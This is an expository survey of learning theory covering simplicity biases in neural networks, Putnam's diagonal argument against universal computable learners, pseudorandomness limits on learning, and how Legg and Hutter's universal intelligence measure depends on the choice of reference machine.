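Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that even untrained models prefer simplicity, and with so many samples, the models' difference from random sequences is not due to chance. But that difference is less than half of one per cent, while training on text that people wrote lowered the average by 37 to 52, so nearly all of the preference on this test came from that text.

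### Later work on neural networks

More recent work has found a stronger preference in other untrained networks. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which yes-or-no function each one computed. Simple functions came up exponentially more often than complicated ones, and changing how the researchers drew the random weights made little difference. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small during training already strongly favours short programs.

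Sterkenburg doubts that such findings make neural networks approximations of Solomonoff's ideal. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which is based on repeated strings. Any learner that assigns probabilities favours whatever is short in some code, so calling a learner "biased towards simplicity" is uninformative unless the code is specified. The experiment is informative because Mingard and colleagues specified one, and because many real datasets are simple by the same measure.

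It is also unclear why the bias helps. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly but inevitably failed on new photographs. Networks that can fit random labels can fit almost anything, so when networks trained on correct labels succeed on new photographs, their success must depend on which of the many rules that fit the data training produces.

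The usual explanation is that they settle on the simplest rule that fits the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the known theorems linking simplicity to good prediction are about small collections of rules, and they know of no comparable theorem about individually simple rules. For instance, the curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, yet they can fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that preferring simple rules is a substantial assumption about the data, and that calling it Occam's razor makes it look like a principle of method. This seems right, though the assumption may still be true.

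The assumption appears to hold better for some data than for others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This qualifies the result of Goldblum and colleagues' experiment with clicks and delays, because a bias can beat chance in many fields without suiting them all equally well.

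### Impossible languages

If the bias is really towards simplicity, networks should be able to learn simple patterns that people never use. Researchers can test this with language. Linguists have identified rules that seem to hold in virtually all human languages, such as the rule that grammar depends on how phrases nest inside one another and never just on counting words. They call a language that breaks such rules "impossible". *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that it would be deeply unethical to raise a child with only an impossible language, but researchers can train a model on one.

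That paper cites several studies in which models learned possible languages more efficiently than impossible ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large difference for the smallest GPT-2, though the experimenters had predicted none. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a version with an artificial negation rule based on odd and even numbers, and 1.81 for a reversed version.

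Other studies disagree. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that in earlier experiments, models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English and had the most trouble with randomly shuffled words. A comparison within one language can also mislead, because some human languages are harder for models than others. *Anything Goes?* (2025) compared languages from several families and found that the models' performance did not separate real languages from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also found no stable boundary, and models often did better on the impossible version.

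Model size may explain some of the conflict. According to *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), the gap between natural and impossible languages narrows as models grow. Larger models learned fully reversed text about as efficiently as natural text, and sometimes more so, but randomly shuffled text remained the hardest to learn.

Kolmogorov complexity predicts this pattern in the larger models. A program can produce reversed text by producing the original and reversing it, which takes only a few extra instructions. Random shuffling adds information that no short program can supply, about 22 bits for each sentence of ten different words. The small GPT-2's trouble with reversed text is harder to explain this way and suggests that small models have a narrower bias.

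On balance, the evidence is against the idea that large language models succeed because they share a specifically human bias about grammar. But it doesn't show that they could succeed without any human structure, because researchers usually make these languages by altering real text, which keeps human vocabulary and subject matter. *Scaling Makes It Possible* attributes the larger models' success to the meaning that survives the alterations.

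### The world or the people who collect the data

All of this evidence may be flawed because people chose the datasets. Someone who compiles a table of flight delays records the airline and the departure time because they expect them to affect delays, and is unlikely to publish a table in which nothing predicts anything. Success on a hundred such tables might show only that networks can find the kinds of pattern people already look for. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their findings hold for all datasets.

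Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, argues that "noise" is just a name for images that mean nothing to humans, so there may be structure that people would never notice or collect. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, prove that networks with many layers can be exponentially more efficient than networks with one when a problem breaks down into small local steps. But they also suggest, in discussing the brain, that local methods may suit the problems that mattered in human evolution rather than every question about the physical world.

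The best reply comes from physics. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) considers all possible black-and-white photographs with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey, of which there are 256 to the power of a million. A list giving the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with a few million adjustable numbers can recognise cats. The paper's explanation is that the laws of physics confine real data to a tiny and unusually simple part of what is imaginable. Things mostly affect their neighbours, the same laws apply everywhere, and only a few quantities interact at once.

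Roberts shows how much these restrictions matter. A set of 100 particles has about 10³⁰ possible interactions if any group can interact, 4,950 if only pairs can, and 99 if the particles are in a line and affect only their immediate neighbours. Without such restrictions, physicists would need to do almost every possible experiment to learn the laws, and the laws would then predict nothing new. Nobody chose how electrons interact to make a dataset easy, so this is strong evidence that some of the simplicity is in the world.

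It is less clear that this simplicity explains the success of neural networks. Lin and colleagues write of the data "we care about", which reintroduces human selection. Batterman and Woodward, in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), add that simple equations for particles don't explain how a network recognises a dog from pixels. They look for the explanation in regularities in the images, which they trace to facts about the world. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, similarly emphasises local structure and how smaller patterns combine into larger ones.

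Sterkenburg and colleagues think the claim that the whole world is simple is too sweeping to explain much, and that how much the world and human selection each contribute varies by field. Someone assembling a scientific dataset may do a lot to make its patterns findable, while people gathering text from the internet do very little. That text is still a human product, so it is weak evidence about data in general.

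Zhang and colleagues' experiment helps separate the two explanations. Their photographs obeyed the same physical laws whether the labels were correct or random, but the networks could predict labels for new photographs only when the labels were correct. Physics makes photographs orderly, but a task also needs a label that depends on that order, and people choose labels such as "cat" because they care about cats. Many other labels would be just as learnable, including some that would matter to a bat but not to a person. The physical world can therefore explain why a preference for simplicity works on so many tasks, but an examiner still has to decide which learnable tasks to count.

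## Putnam's proof that no computable learner succeeds on every computable pattern

A preference for simple patterns works on many kinds of data, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no single program can learn every pattern that a program can generate. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence, another program can generate a sequence on which every prediction is wrong.

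Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963), Putnam argued that no such rules could match "any reasonably good inductive judge". According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam set two requirements for the rules. They must eventually detect any computable pattern, as Putnam thought scientists would, and they must be computable, or nobody could follow them. Putnam proved that no rules can meet both requirements.

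### Doing the opposite

The construction works for any computable predictor of 0s and 1s:

1. Run the predictor before any symbols have appeared, and write down the opposite of its prediction.
2. Give it the sequence so far, run it again, and write down the opposite of its new prediction.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

The predictor is wrong every time. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each answer. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of changing the symbols along the diagonal of a list of sequences to produce one that is not on the list.

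For example, suppose the predictor's rule is "predict the commoner symbol so far, and 0 on a tie".

| Sequence so far | 0s | 1s | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence is 101010..., and the predictor gets every digit wrong, while guessing by coin toss would get about half right. The trivial rule "start with 1, then always switch" predicts it perfectly.

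Putnam's argument also works against predictors that output probabilities. Each next symbol is chosen to be the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the right answer never gets a probability above one half. For predictors that guess at random, Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program can estimate the probability of each guess and make the less likely one the next symbol, which keeps the success rate at about one half or below.

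The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages under equal weights, and critics could reject those weights. Putnam's proof uses no averages or weights. Every sequence it considers follows an exact rule, so it does not assume a random universe. It also allows the learner unlimited time, memory and data. But it proves only that each computable learner fails on some computable pattern, so some learners could still be far better than others.

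### Why Solomonoff induction is not a counterexample

Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs, learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. If a program could carry it out, reversing its predictions would produce a computable sequence on which it failed. The reversed predictions still define a sequence, but no program can generate it, so Solomonoff's guarantee does not cover it.

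Sterkenburg considers whether approximating Solomonoff's probabilities is good enough. A computer can produce estimates that eventually settle on these probabilities, but it can't tell how close the latest estimate is. To make a prediction, someone has to decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it. If no program could make it, a computer can't carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg concludes that examining which bias a learner has is more useful than aiming for universality. This seems right, since an approximation loses the universality that set Solomonoff's method apart.

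### How complex a predictor has to be

Legg investigated a less ambitious goal, a simple predictor that learns every sequence up to some level of complexity. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence with Kolmogorov complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

The proof uses Putnam's construction. The program for a predictor's opposite sequence is only a fixed c bits longer than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were less than n − c bits, its opposite sequence would have a complexity below n bits and would be one of the sequences the predictor is supposed to learn. This is a contradiction, because the predictor gets every term of its opposite sequence wrong.

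About n bits are also enough, because the predictor can work from a stored count of the programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have printed one symbol more than the data contain. It then picks one whose output matches the data and predicts that program's next symbol. Once the data are long enough, only the programs that print forever produce that many symbols. For n = 1,000, storing the count takes about 1,021 bits.

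Legg's theorem applies to predictors that must learn *all* the sequences up to a given complexity. A single complex sequence can still have a simple predictor. For example, "always predict 0" learns a sequence that starts with a million patternless digits and continues with endless 0s.

It also depends on sequences that are extremely slow to generate. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol a program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program that matches the sequence so far. After 30 symbols, this takes up to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 146 years at a billion steps a second. The sequences that require a long predictor take even longer to generate, so nobody is likely to encounter one. Legg concludes that elegant and highly general computable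 theories of prediction "simply do not exist", but a short though hopelessly slow predictor does exist for sequences that a program can generate in a reasonable time.

Legg also found a limit on what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. In any consistent system of axioms, once a level of complexity is high enough, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proven to do so. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor that powerful has no short description. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits.

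### How common failure is

Putnam's construction gives one failure for each predictor. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares all of a predictor's failures with all of its successes. Suppose a predictor makes no mistakes after the first 50 symbols of a sequence. The rest of the sequence is then what it predicts, so those 50 symbols determine everything that follows. Each success therefore corresponds to some finite beginning. There are only as many finite beginnings as whole numbers, but there are more infinite sequences than that. So any predictor, computable or not, fails on far more sequences than it learns.

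That comparison includes sequences with no pattern, which no one would expect a learner to predict. If only computable sequences count, the set on which the predictor succeeds and the set on which it fails are both infinite and the same size, so Belot compares them using a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence by as many symbols as they like. The first wants the predictor's mistakes to become rare, and the second wants to prevent this. If the sequence has 40 symbols, the second player can add 40 that the predictor gets wrong, so at least half of its predictions have been mistakes. By doubling the sequence this way every turn, the second player always wins. If the predictor is computable, so is this strategy. Belot concludes that even among computable sequences, success is "incomparably less common" than failure.

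Belot calls these results absolute because they don't rely on assigning probabilities or weights to the sequences. But most of them depend on a topology, which here defines how close sequences are to each other. Belot uses a standard one, in which two sequences are close if they have the same terms for a long stretch from the start.

Sets that are tiny in this sense can still be very probable. The sequences in which the share of 1s approaches one half form such a set, because the second player could keep pushing the share away from one half, but tossing a fair coin forever produces one of these sequences with probability 1. Belot's theorems therefore do not show that a learner will probably fail. Whether it will depends on which sequences the world tends to produce, so Belot describes choosing a way of learning as "a bet about what the world is like".

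### Short programs with unpredictable output

Legg's predictor is slow, which leaves open what a fast learner can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a short random key into a much longer string of digits. A generator is secure if no fast program can predict the next digit noticeably better than chance. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

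Suppose the key has 256 bits and the generator's code has 5,000. The output then has a Kolmogorov complexity of only about 5,256 bits, even if it is a billion digits long. With unlimited time, a learner could try every key, discard those that contradict the data, and predict whatever most of the remaining keys predict. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining keys, so the learner would make at most 256 mistakes. But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, far too many for any computer to try, so a pattern with low Kolmogorov complexity can be impossible to learn in practice.

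This limit applies to learners that don't know the key. A program with one key built in would predict that key's output perfectly but would be useless for almost all other keys.

The same limit applies to labelling. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography*, a 2002 survey, describes pseudorandom functions, which have short descriptions but look random to any fast test. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), no efficient learner can master a class of rules that includes a family of these functions, because a tester could use such a learner to tell them from random ones. The tester would train the learner on some of the labels and then ask it for a new one. If the learner answered correctly much more often than chance, the function would be pseudorandom, since nobody can predict truly random labels. *Quantum hardness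 of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) extends the argument to learners that run on quantum computers and choose their own examples, provided the functions are secure against quantum attack.

These results assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, though modern cryptography relies on it. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves a general equivalence between the existence of pseudorandom functions and the difficulty of learning. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows how a sufficiently general efficient learner would rule out one-way functions, and therefore secure cryptography based on them.

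This makes the computing budget much more important for an examiner. Simplicity weighting gives considerable weight to some tasks that no practical learner can do. A learner with unlimited computation does well on them by trying every key, but under a realistic limit every learner scores close to chance, so the tasks no longer help to rank learners.

### Whether the failures are contrived

One of Putnam's examples was a law under which red objects occupy the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. Sterkenburg recounts Carnap's objection that "no physicist would seriously consider" it, and his proposal to count only laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam thought that scientists could establish the prime-number law from evidence, and that an adequate formal method should therefore be able to as well.

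Carnap's objection is weak when the predictor is crude. The sequence 101010..., for example, has a finite-span law and is no stranger than the alternation of day and night. The objection is more persuasive for a sophisticated predictor, because there is no obvious reason to expect a natural process to run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite. But an opponent in a game might have a reason to do so, and encrypted messages are a common example of data designed to be unpredictable.

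Restricting the laws as Carnap proposed avoids Putnam's proof. A sequence with an exact finite-span law eventually repeats itself, and a program can list all such sequences, so one computable predictor can learn them all. The restriction may be sensible, but it works only by limiting which tasks count.

### Widening a learner

Another reply is that a programmer can always fix a known failure. Putnam agreed, and Belot gives a method. The new predictor alternates between two rules, switching whenever the current one makes a mistake. If either rule would eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, so will the new predictor.

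Combining "predict the more common symbol" with "always switch" fixes the failure on the sequence 101010... But it still fails on 11001100..., another very simple sequence, in which every symbol is the opposite of what the combination predicts. A program that automatically kept adding prediction rules would also fail on some sequence, because it would still be a single program and the same construction would apply to it.

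Putnam's own solution was a method that tests hypotheses as scientists propose them and keeps the earliest one that fits all the data. It will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked in 1994 why Carnap's method should not have the same outside help. Sterkenburg adds that no program could supply every computable hypothesis without also supplying something else, such as programs that stop printing. Putnam's method therefore succeeds on every computable pattern only if its source of hypotheses is not computable. Belot considers it plausible that all natural and artificial learners are computable, in which case people must also fail on some computable patterns.

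### Comparing learners by their ranges

Learners can still be compared even though none is best. A learner's range is the set of sequences it learns. One range strictly contains another if it includes every sequence in the other and at least one more.

| Predictor | Range | Opposite sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Sequences that end in unbroken 1s | 000000... |
| Commoner symbol, 0 on a tie | Sequences that end in unbroken 0s or unbroken 1s | 101010... |
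| Start with 1, then always switch | Sequences that end in strict alternation | 000000... |
| The last two combined | Sequences that end in any of these ways | 110011... |

The second range strictly contains the first, and the fourth strictly contains the other three. No weighting of the sequences could make "always 1" the broader learner. Putnam's construction also shows that any computable predictor's range is strictly contained in another's, so this kind of improvement never ends.

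These comparisons still need most of a frame of reference, because the examiner has to specify which sequences count, what counts as learning one, and how much computation to allow. The combined predictor covers a wider range of sequences, but it can take longer to settle on the right rule.

Many pairs can't be ranked this way. Belot points out that reversing all of a predictor's answers gives another predictor whose range doesn't overlap with the original's. The ranges of the second and third predictors in the table don't overlap either. To call either of them more general, an examiner would have to decide how much constant sequences matter compared with alternating ones.

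## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and its reference machine

Comparing learners by the range of patterns they can learn leaves many pairs unranked. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the main attempt at a measure that is "in no way anthropocentric", puts every learner on a single scale from 0 to 1. It weights environments by their simplicity, which avoids having to list the abilities that matter but still requires choosing the reference machine used to measure simplicity. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this choice can put almost any agent near the top of the scale, including one that does nothing.

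### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a learner that acts, and an environment is a task it acts in. In each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

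The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so an environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024. The coin game counts as computable because a program can work out the probabilities, even though it can't predict the tosses.

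No environment may give a total reward of more than 1. Legg and Hutter chose this rule so that they would not have to decide how much to discount later rewards. Each environment's program determines how its reward is spread over time.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. Their example of the difference is an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which is complex but trivially easy. They chose complexity because they want agents to benefit, on average, from preferring the simplest explanation of what they have seen. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that this preference for short programs suits answers, whereas the programs here are questions. Longer programs are usually harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes, however, that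 with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

### From random actions to AIXI

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so Legg and Hutter rank their sample agents by argument rather than calculation. An agent that acts at random comes last, apart from any that try to do badly. Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well but is useless at everything else, and chess has little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. A simple table learner ranks above both. It records the average reward that followed each action after each observation, and takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

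The table learner still misses some very simple patterns. If an environment rewards only switching between "up" and "down", the agent has to remember its last action, so a version with a longer memory scores higher. Another environment models a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little each round, while climbing earns nothing but leads to a ride worth more than five times two rounds of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward usually stays at the bottom, so one that adds up the next two does better.

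AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same sum that defines the score. It extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. It weighs possible environments much as Solomonoff's learner weighs programs, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

No computer can run AIXI, but a computable agent can come as close to its score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with an agent that stores AIXI's actions for the first k rounds in a table and then repeats a single action forever. If k is large enough, the rewards after round k add very little to the score. Putnam proved that every computable learner fails on some computable patterns, but such failures barely lower this agent's score because they have little weight or come too late.

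The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine hardly seems intelligent if it holds a conversation by looking up answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how a high-scoring agent works. This is consistent with their decision to put no limit on an agent's resources, but it means a high score is not evidence of an efficient method.

People might not score very high on this measure. Legg and Hutter expect a human to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some machine-learning algorithms would do better overall. There is a little evidence for this. In a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that used small artificial environments, people did no better than a simple table-based algorithm. Legg and Veness (2011), who mention the test in *An Approximation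 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspect that its random patterns suited algorithms. Even so, the measure is clearly not designed around human strengths, since humans may do badly on it.

### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The reference machine affects every weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter's main defence is the invariance theorem. For any two universal Turing machines U and W, there is a constant c such that

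|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c

for every object x. Here c is the length of the longer of the two translating programs. Changing machines can therefore raise or lower an environment's weight by a factor of at most 2^c.

The theorem limits how much an agent's score can change, but the ranking of agents can still change. Suppose agent A earns a reward of 1 in environment 1, agent B earns 1 in environment 2, and neither earns anything elsewhere.

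| Reference machine | Complexity of environment 1 | Complexity of environment 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 bits | 5 bits | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| W | 6 bits | 4 bits | 1/64 | 1/16 |

A is ahead on U and B is ahead on W, although neither complexity has changed by more than 3 bits. In general, the theorem guarantees that A stays ahead only if A's score is more than 2^(2c) times B's. Even if c is only 10 bits, A's score must be about a million times higher. Few agents' scores will differ by that much, since even a random agent collects some reward in easy environments.

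Hibbard proved that the change can be extreme. For any environment, some reference machine gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives all other environments an arbitrarily small combined weight. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, and every other working program must start with a long string of zeros. Suppose the chosen environment is chess, and that Deep Blue earns 0.9 there while the table learner earns 0.1. Deep Blue then scores at least 0.45 and the table learner little more than 0.05, which reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking.

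Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change "the relative intelligence of agents". In the same list of properties, they say that the measure does not depend on any subjective criteria, but this is true only once someone has chosen the machine.

Changing the reference machine harms prediction less than it harms action. Solomonoff induction on a different machine makes at most a fixed number of extra errors, because the data eventually correct its initial weights. AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. If AIXI's initial weights make an action look disastrous, it may never try that action and so never learn whether the weights were wrong.

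### Leike and Hutter's bad machines

Leike and Hutter built their central example on this weakness. They start with a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) that a program can follow. They then define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They design a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight, and they call the resulting initial weights a dogmatic prior.

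While the agent follows the policy, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the normal ones, so the agent can't get evidence against it. Suppose the threatening environment has 100 times the weight of all other environments combined. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 1/100 of the maximum by doing so. The policy can be very poor. If it predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, although tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

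Some computable policies earn almost the lowest possible score, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one of them. An AIXI built for one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another.

The same thing can happen if only the examiner's machine changes. Leike and Hutter give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

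Any computable policy can also score close to the maximum, even "do nothing". With a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, the best possible agent does nothing for a very long time and gains little from what it does afterwards, so an agent that never acts scores almost as much. The maximum may be low, since the construction works by making the alternatives worse. But giving most of the weight to an environment that fully rewards inactivity makes the score high just as easily.

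If agents have a fixed lifetime, the reference machine can give every policy the same score. Suppose an agent lives for 100 rounds and chooses 0 or 1 in each. Leike and Hutter's machine treats the first 100 bits of every program as a key and reverses the agent's choice wherever the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so the environment in effect receives random choices whatever the agent does. The result is the same as in the no-free-lunch theorems, even though the weights still favour short programs.

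An examiner could try to avoid these problems by comparing agents without weighting environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other agent is too. If two agents ever act differently, some computable environment leads both to that point and then gives full reward for one agent's choice and none for the other's, so each agent does better than the other in some environment. Some predictors learn everything that others learn and more, but no agent dominates another in this way when they are compared by total reward across all computable environments.

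These proofs establish that an agent has no universal intelligence score until someone specifies a reference machine. They also show that some reference machines are bad, but not that ordinary ones are.

### The search for a natural machine

An obvious reply is to exclude contrived machines, and Müller tried to find a mathematical way to do so in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. In his example, he takes an ordinary machine and a string of a million random digits, which almost certainly has no short program. A second machine prints that string when given the program "0". If a program starts with "1", the second machine runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would. The probability that a random program prints the string is about 1 in 2^1,000,000 on the ordinary machine and more than one half on the second.

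The contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Müller hoped to use this difference to measure how natural a machine is. If a universal machine receives random bits, each bit can make it behave like another machine, which produces a random walk from machine to machine. Natural machines should be easy to imitate, so the walk should visit them more often. The long-run share of visits to each machine would then be its weight, and averaging over all machines would remove the need to choose one.

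Müller proved that these long-run shares do not exist. The proof uses an endless chain of universal machines, in which the walk moves from machine i to the next with probability 1 − 1/2^i. Multiplying these probabilities shows that a walk that reaches the first machine has at least about a 29% chance of following the chain forever. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

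A smaller set of machines can have stable shares, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that if one set works, so does another in which every machine's outputs have been systematically renamed. The choice is like deciding whether to list the particles' positions or velocities first when recording the state of a box of gas. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence completely must fail. The theorems cover only Müller's own method, so they don't prove this wider conclusion, but the argument for it is good because nothing in the mathematics of computation favours one set of names over another.

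Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine instead. This excludes Müller's million-digit machine but may not exclude a dogmatic one. If the threat has 100 times the weight of everything else, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The program that translates in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Leike and Hutter point out that a complexity limit only shifts the choice to another machine, because complexity also has to be measured on some machine.

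### Testing agents on one simple machine

Legg and Veness tested whether an ordinary machine gives sensible results. They chose BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and added one that writes a random symbol. They generated programs at random, which made short ones more common and avoided calculating any Kolmogorov complexities. Each program served as an environment that wrote a reward and an observation and could read the agent's actions. Since some programs never stop, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran every program with its rewards reversed, so that random actions would score zero on average.

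Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the scores were in the order they expected. From lowest to highest, the agents were one that acts at random, one that only tracks the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The results were similar when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, swapped the order of reward and observation, or allowed more computing time.

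This is encouraging evidence that small changes to a simple machine don't alter the ranking of ordinary agents. But variants of BF are much more alike than two unrelated languages, and Legg and Veness say that BF was the only machine they tried. They expect a machine based on Lisp, a language built around lists, to give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one based on Prolog to give more weight to environments with logical rules. The expected order of the agents was also the researchers' own, so the agreement supports the test only as far as their expectations were right.

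Another way to reduce the reference machine's influence is to choose the questions carefully. In Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's C-test, from 1998, test-takers supply missing letters in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. The test includes only questions for which one explanation is much simpler than all the others, so a modest change of machine doesn't change the right answer. But its scope is narrower. The sequences don't respond to anything the test-taker does, so the C-test can't measure exploration. Preparing it also takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

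### Standards that do not depend on the machine

Leike and Hutter discuss a standard that doesn't depend on the reference machine. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best possible shrinks to zero over time. AIXI fails this standard because it may stop exploring too soon. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent designed to explore more, meets it.

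To rule out every possibility, BayesExp has to try actions that it calculates are probably very damaging or dangerous. The standard doesn't penalise this properly, because it compares the agent with the best that anyone could do *from its current position*. An agent that falls into an inescapable pit, where every action earns nothing, therefore counts as optimal from then on. The standard also doesn't measure how well an agent does over any finite period. It avoids weighting environments, but few examiners would want to score agents this way.

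Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, replaces the weights with an election. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, however small the margin. With infinitely many voters, counting votes doesn't settle the result, so a rule must specify which sets of environments win. The rule is an ultrafilter, which requires that either a set or its complement wins and that the overlap of any two winning sets also wins.

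Some of these rules let a single environment decide every comparison. Alexander rejects them because, in any one environment without randomness, an agent can match any other by following a fixed list of actions, regardless of what it observes. Other rules avoid this, but nobody can write one out explicitly. If agent A outperforms agent B in every even-numbered environment and B outperforms A in every odd-numbered one, the choice among valid rules determines which is more intelligent. Alexander accepts this, describing the ultrafilter that defines the rule as a "catch-all parameter" that could include preferences such as how much risk to tolerate.

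### Attempts at a less arbitrary measure

Hibbard repairs the measure by making its environments more like the physical world. An early version used every environment with a limited number of internal states and gave equal weight to those with the same number. If no environment can return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, another no-free-lunch result. Hibbard therefore proposed weighting environments by the length of their programs in an ordinary programming language. A minimum length would prevent a few tiny programs from dominating, and a maximum would keep the number of environments finite.

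Hibbard proposes that actions and observations be numbers rather than arbitrary symbols, because numbers describe much of the physical world and make similar situations easier to recognise. This deliberately favours environments that resemble ours. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard again concludes that an unbiased measure requires some constraint on the reference machine. The constraint seems sensible, but it relies on judgements about which features of the world matter.

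*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective, because what a program does depends on the hardware or interpreter that runs it. Bennett compares separating the two to Descartes's division between mind and body, and instead treats the agent as part of its environment. Learning then means finding the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, which is the one compatible with the most possible outcomes. For instance, "turn on a light" is weaker than "turn on the kitchen light". Weakness depends on what a rule permits, not on its length in symbols.

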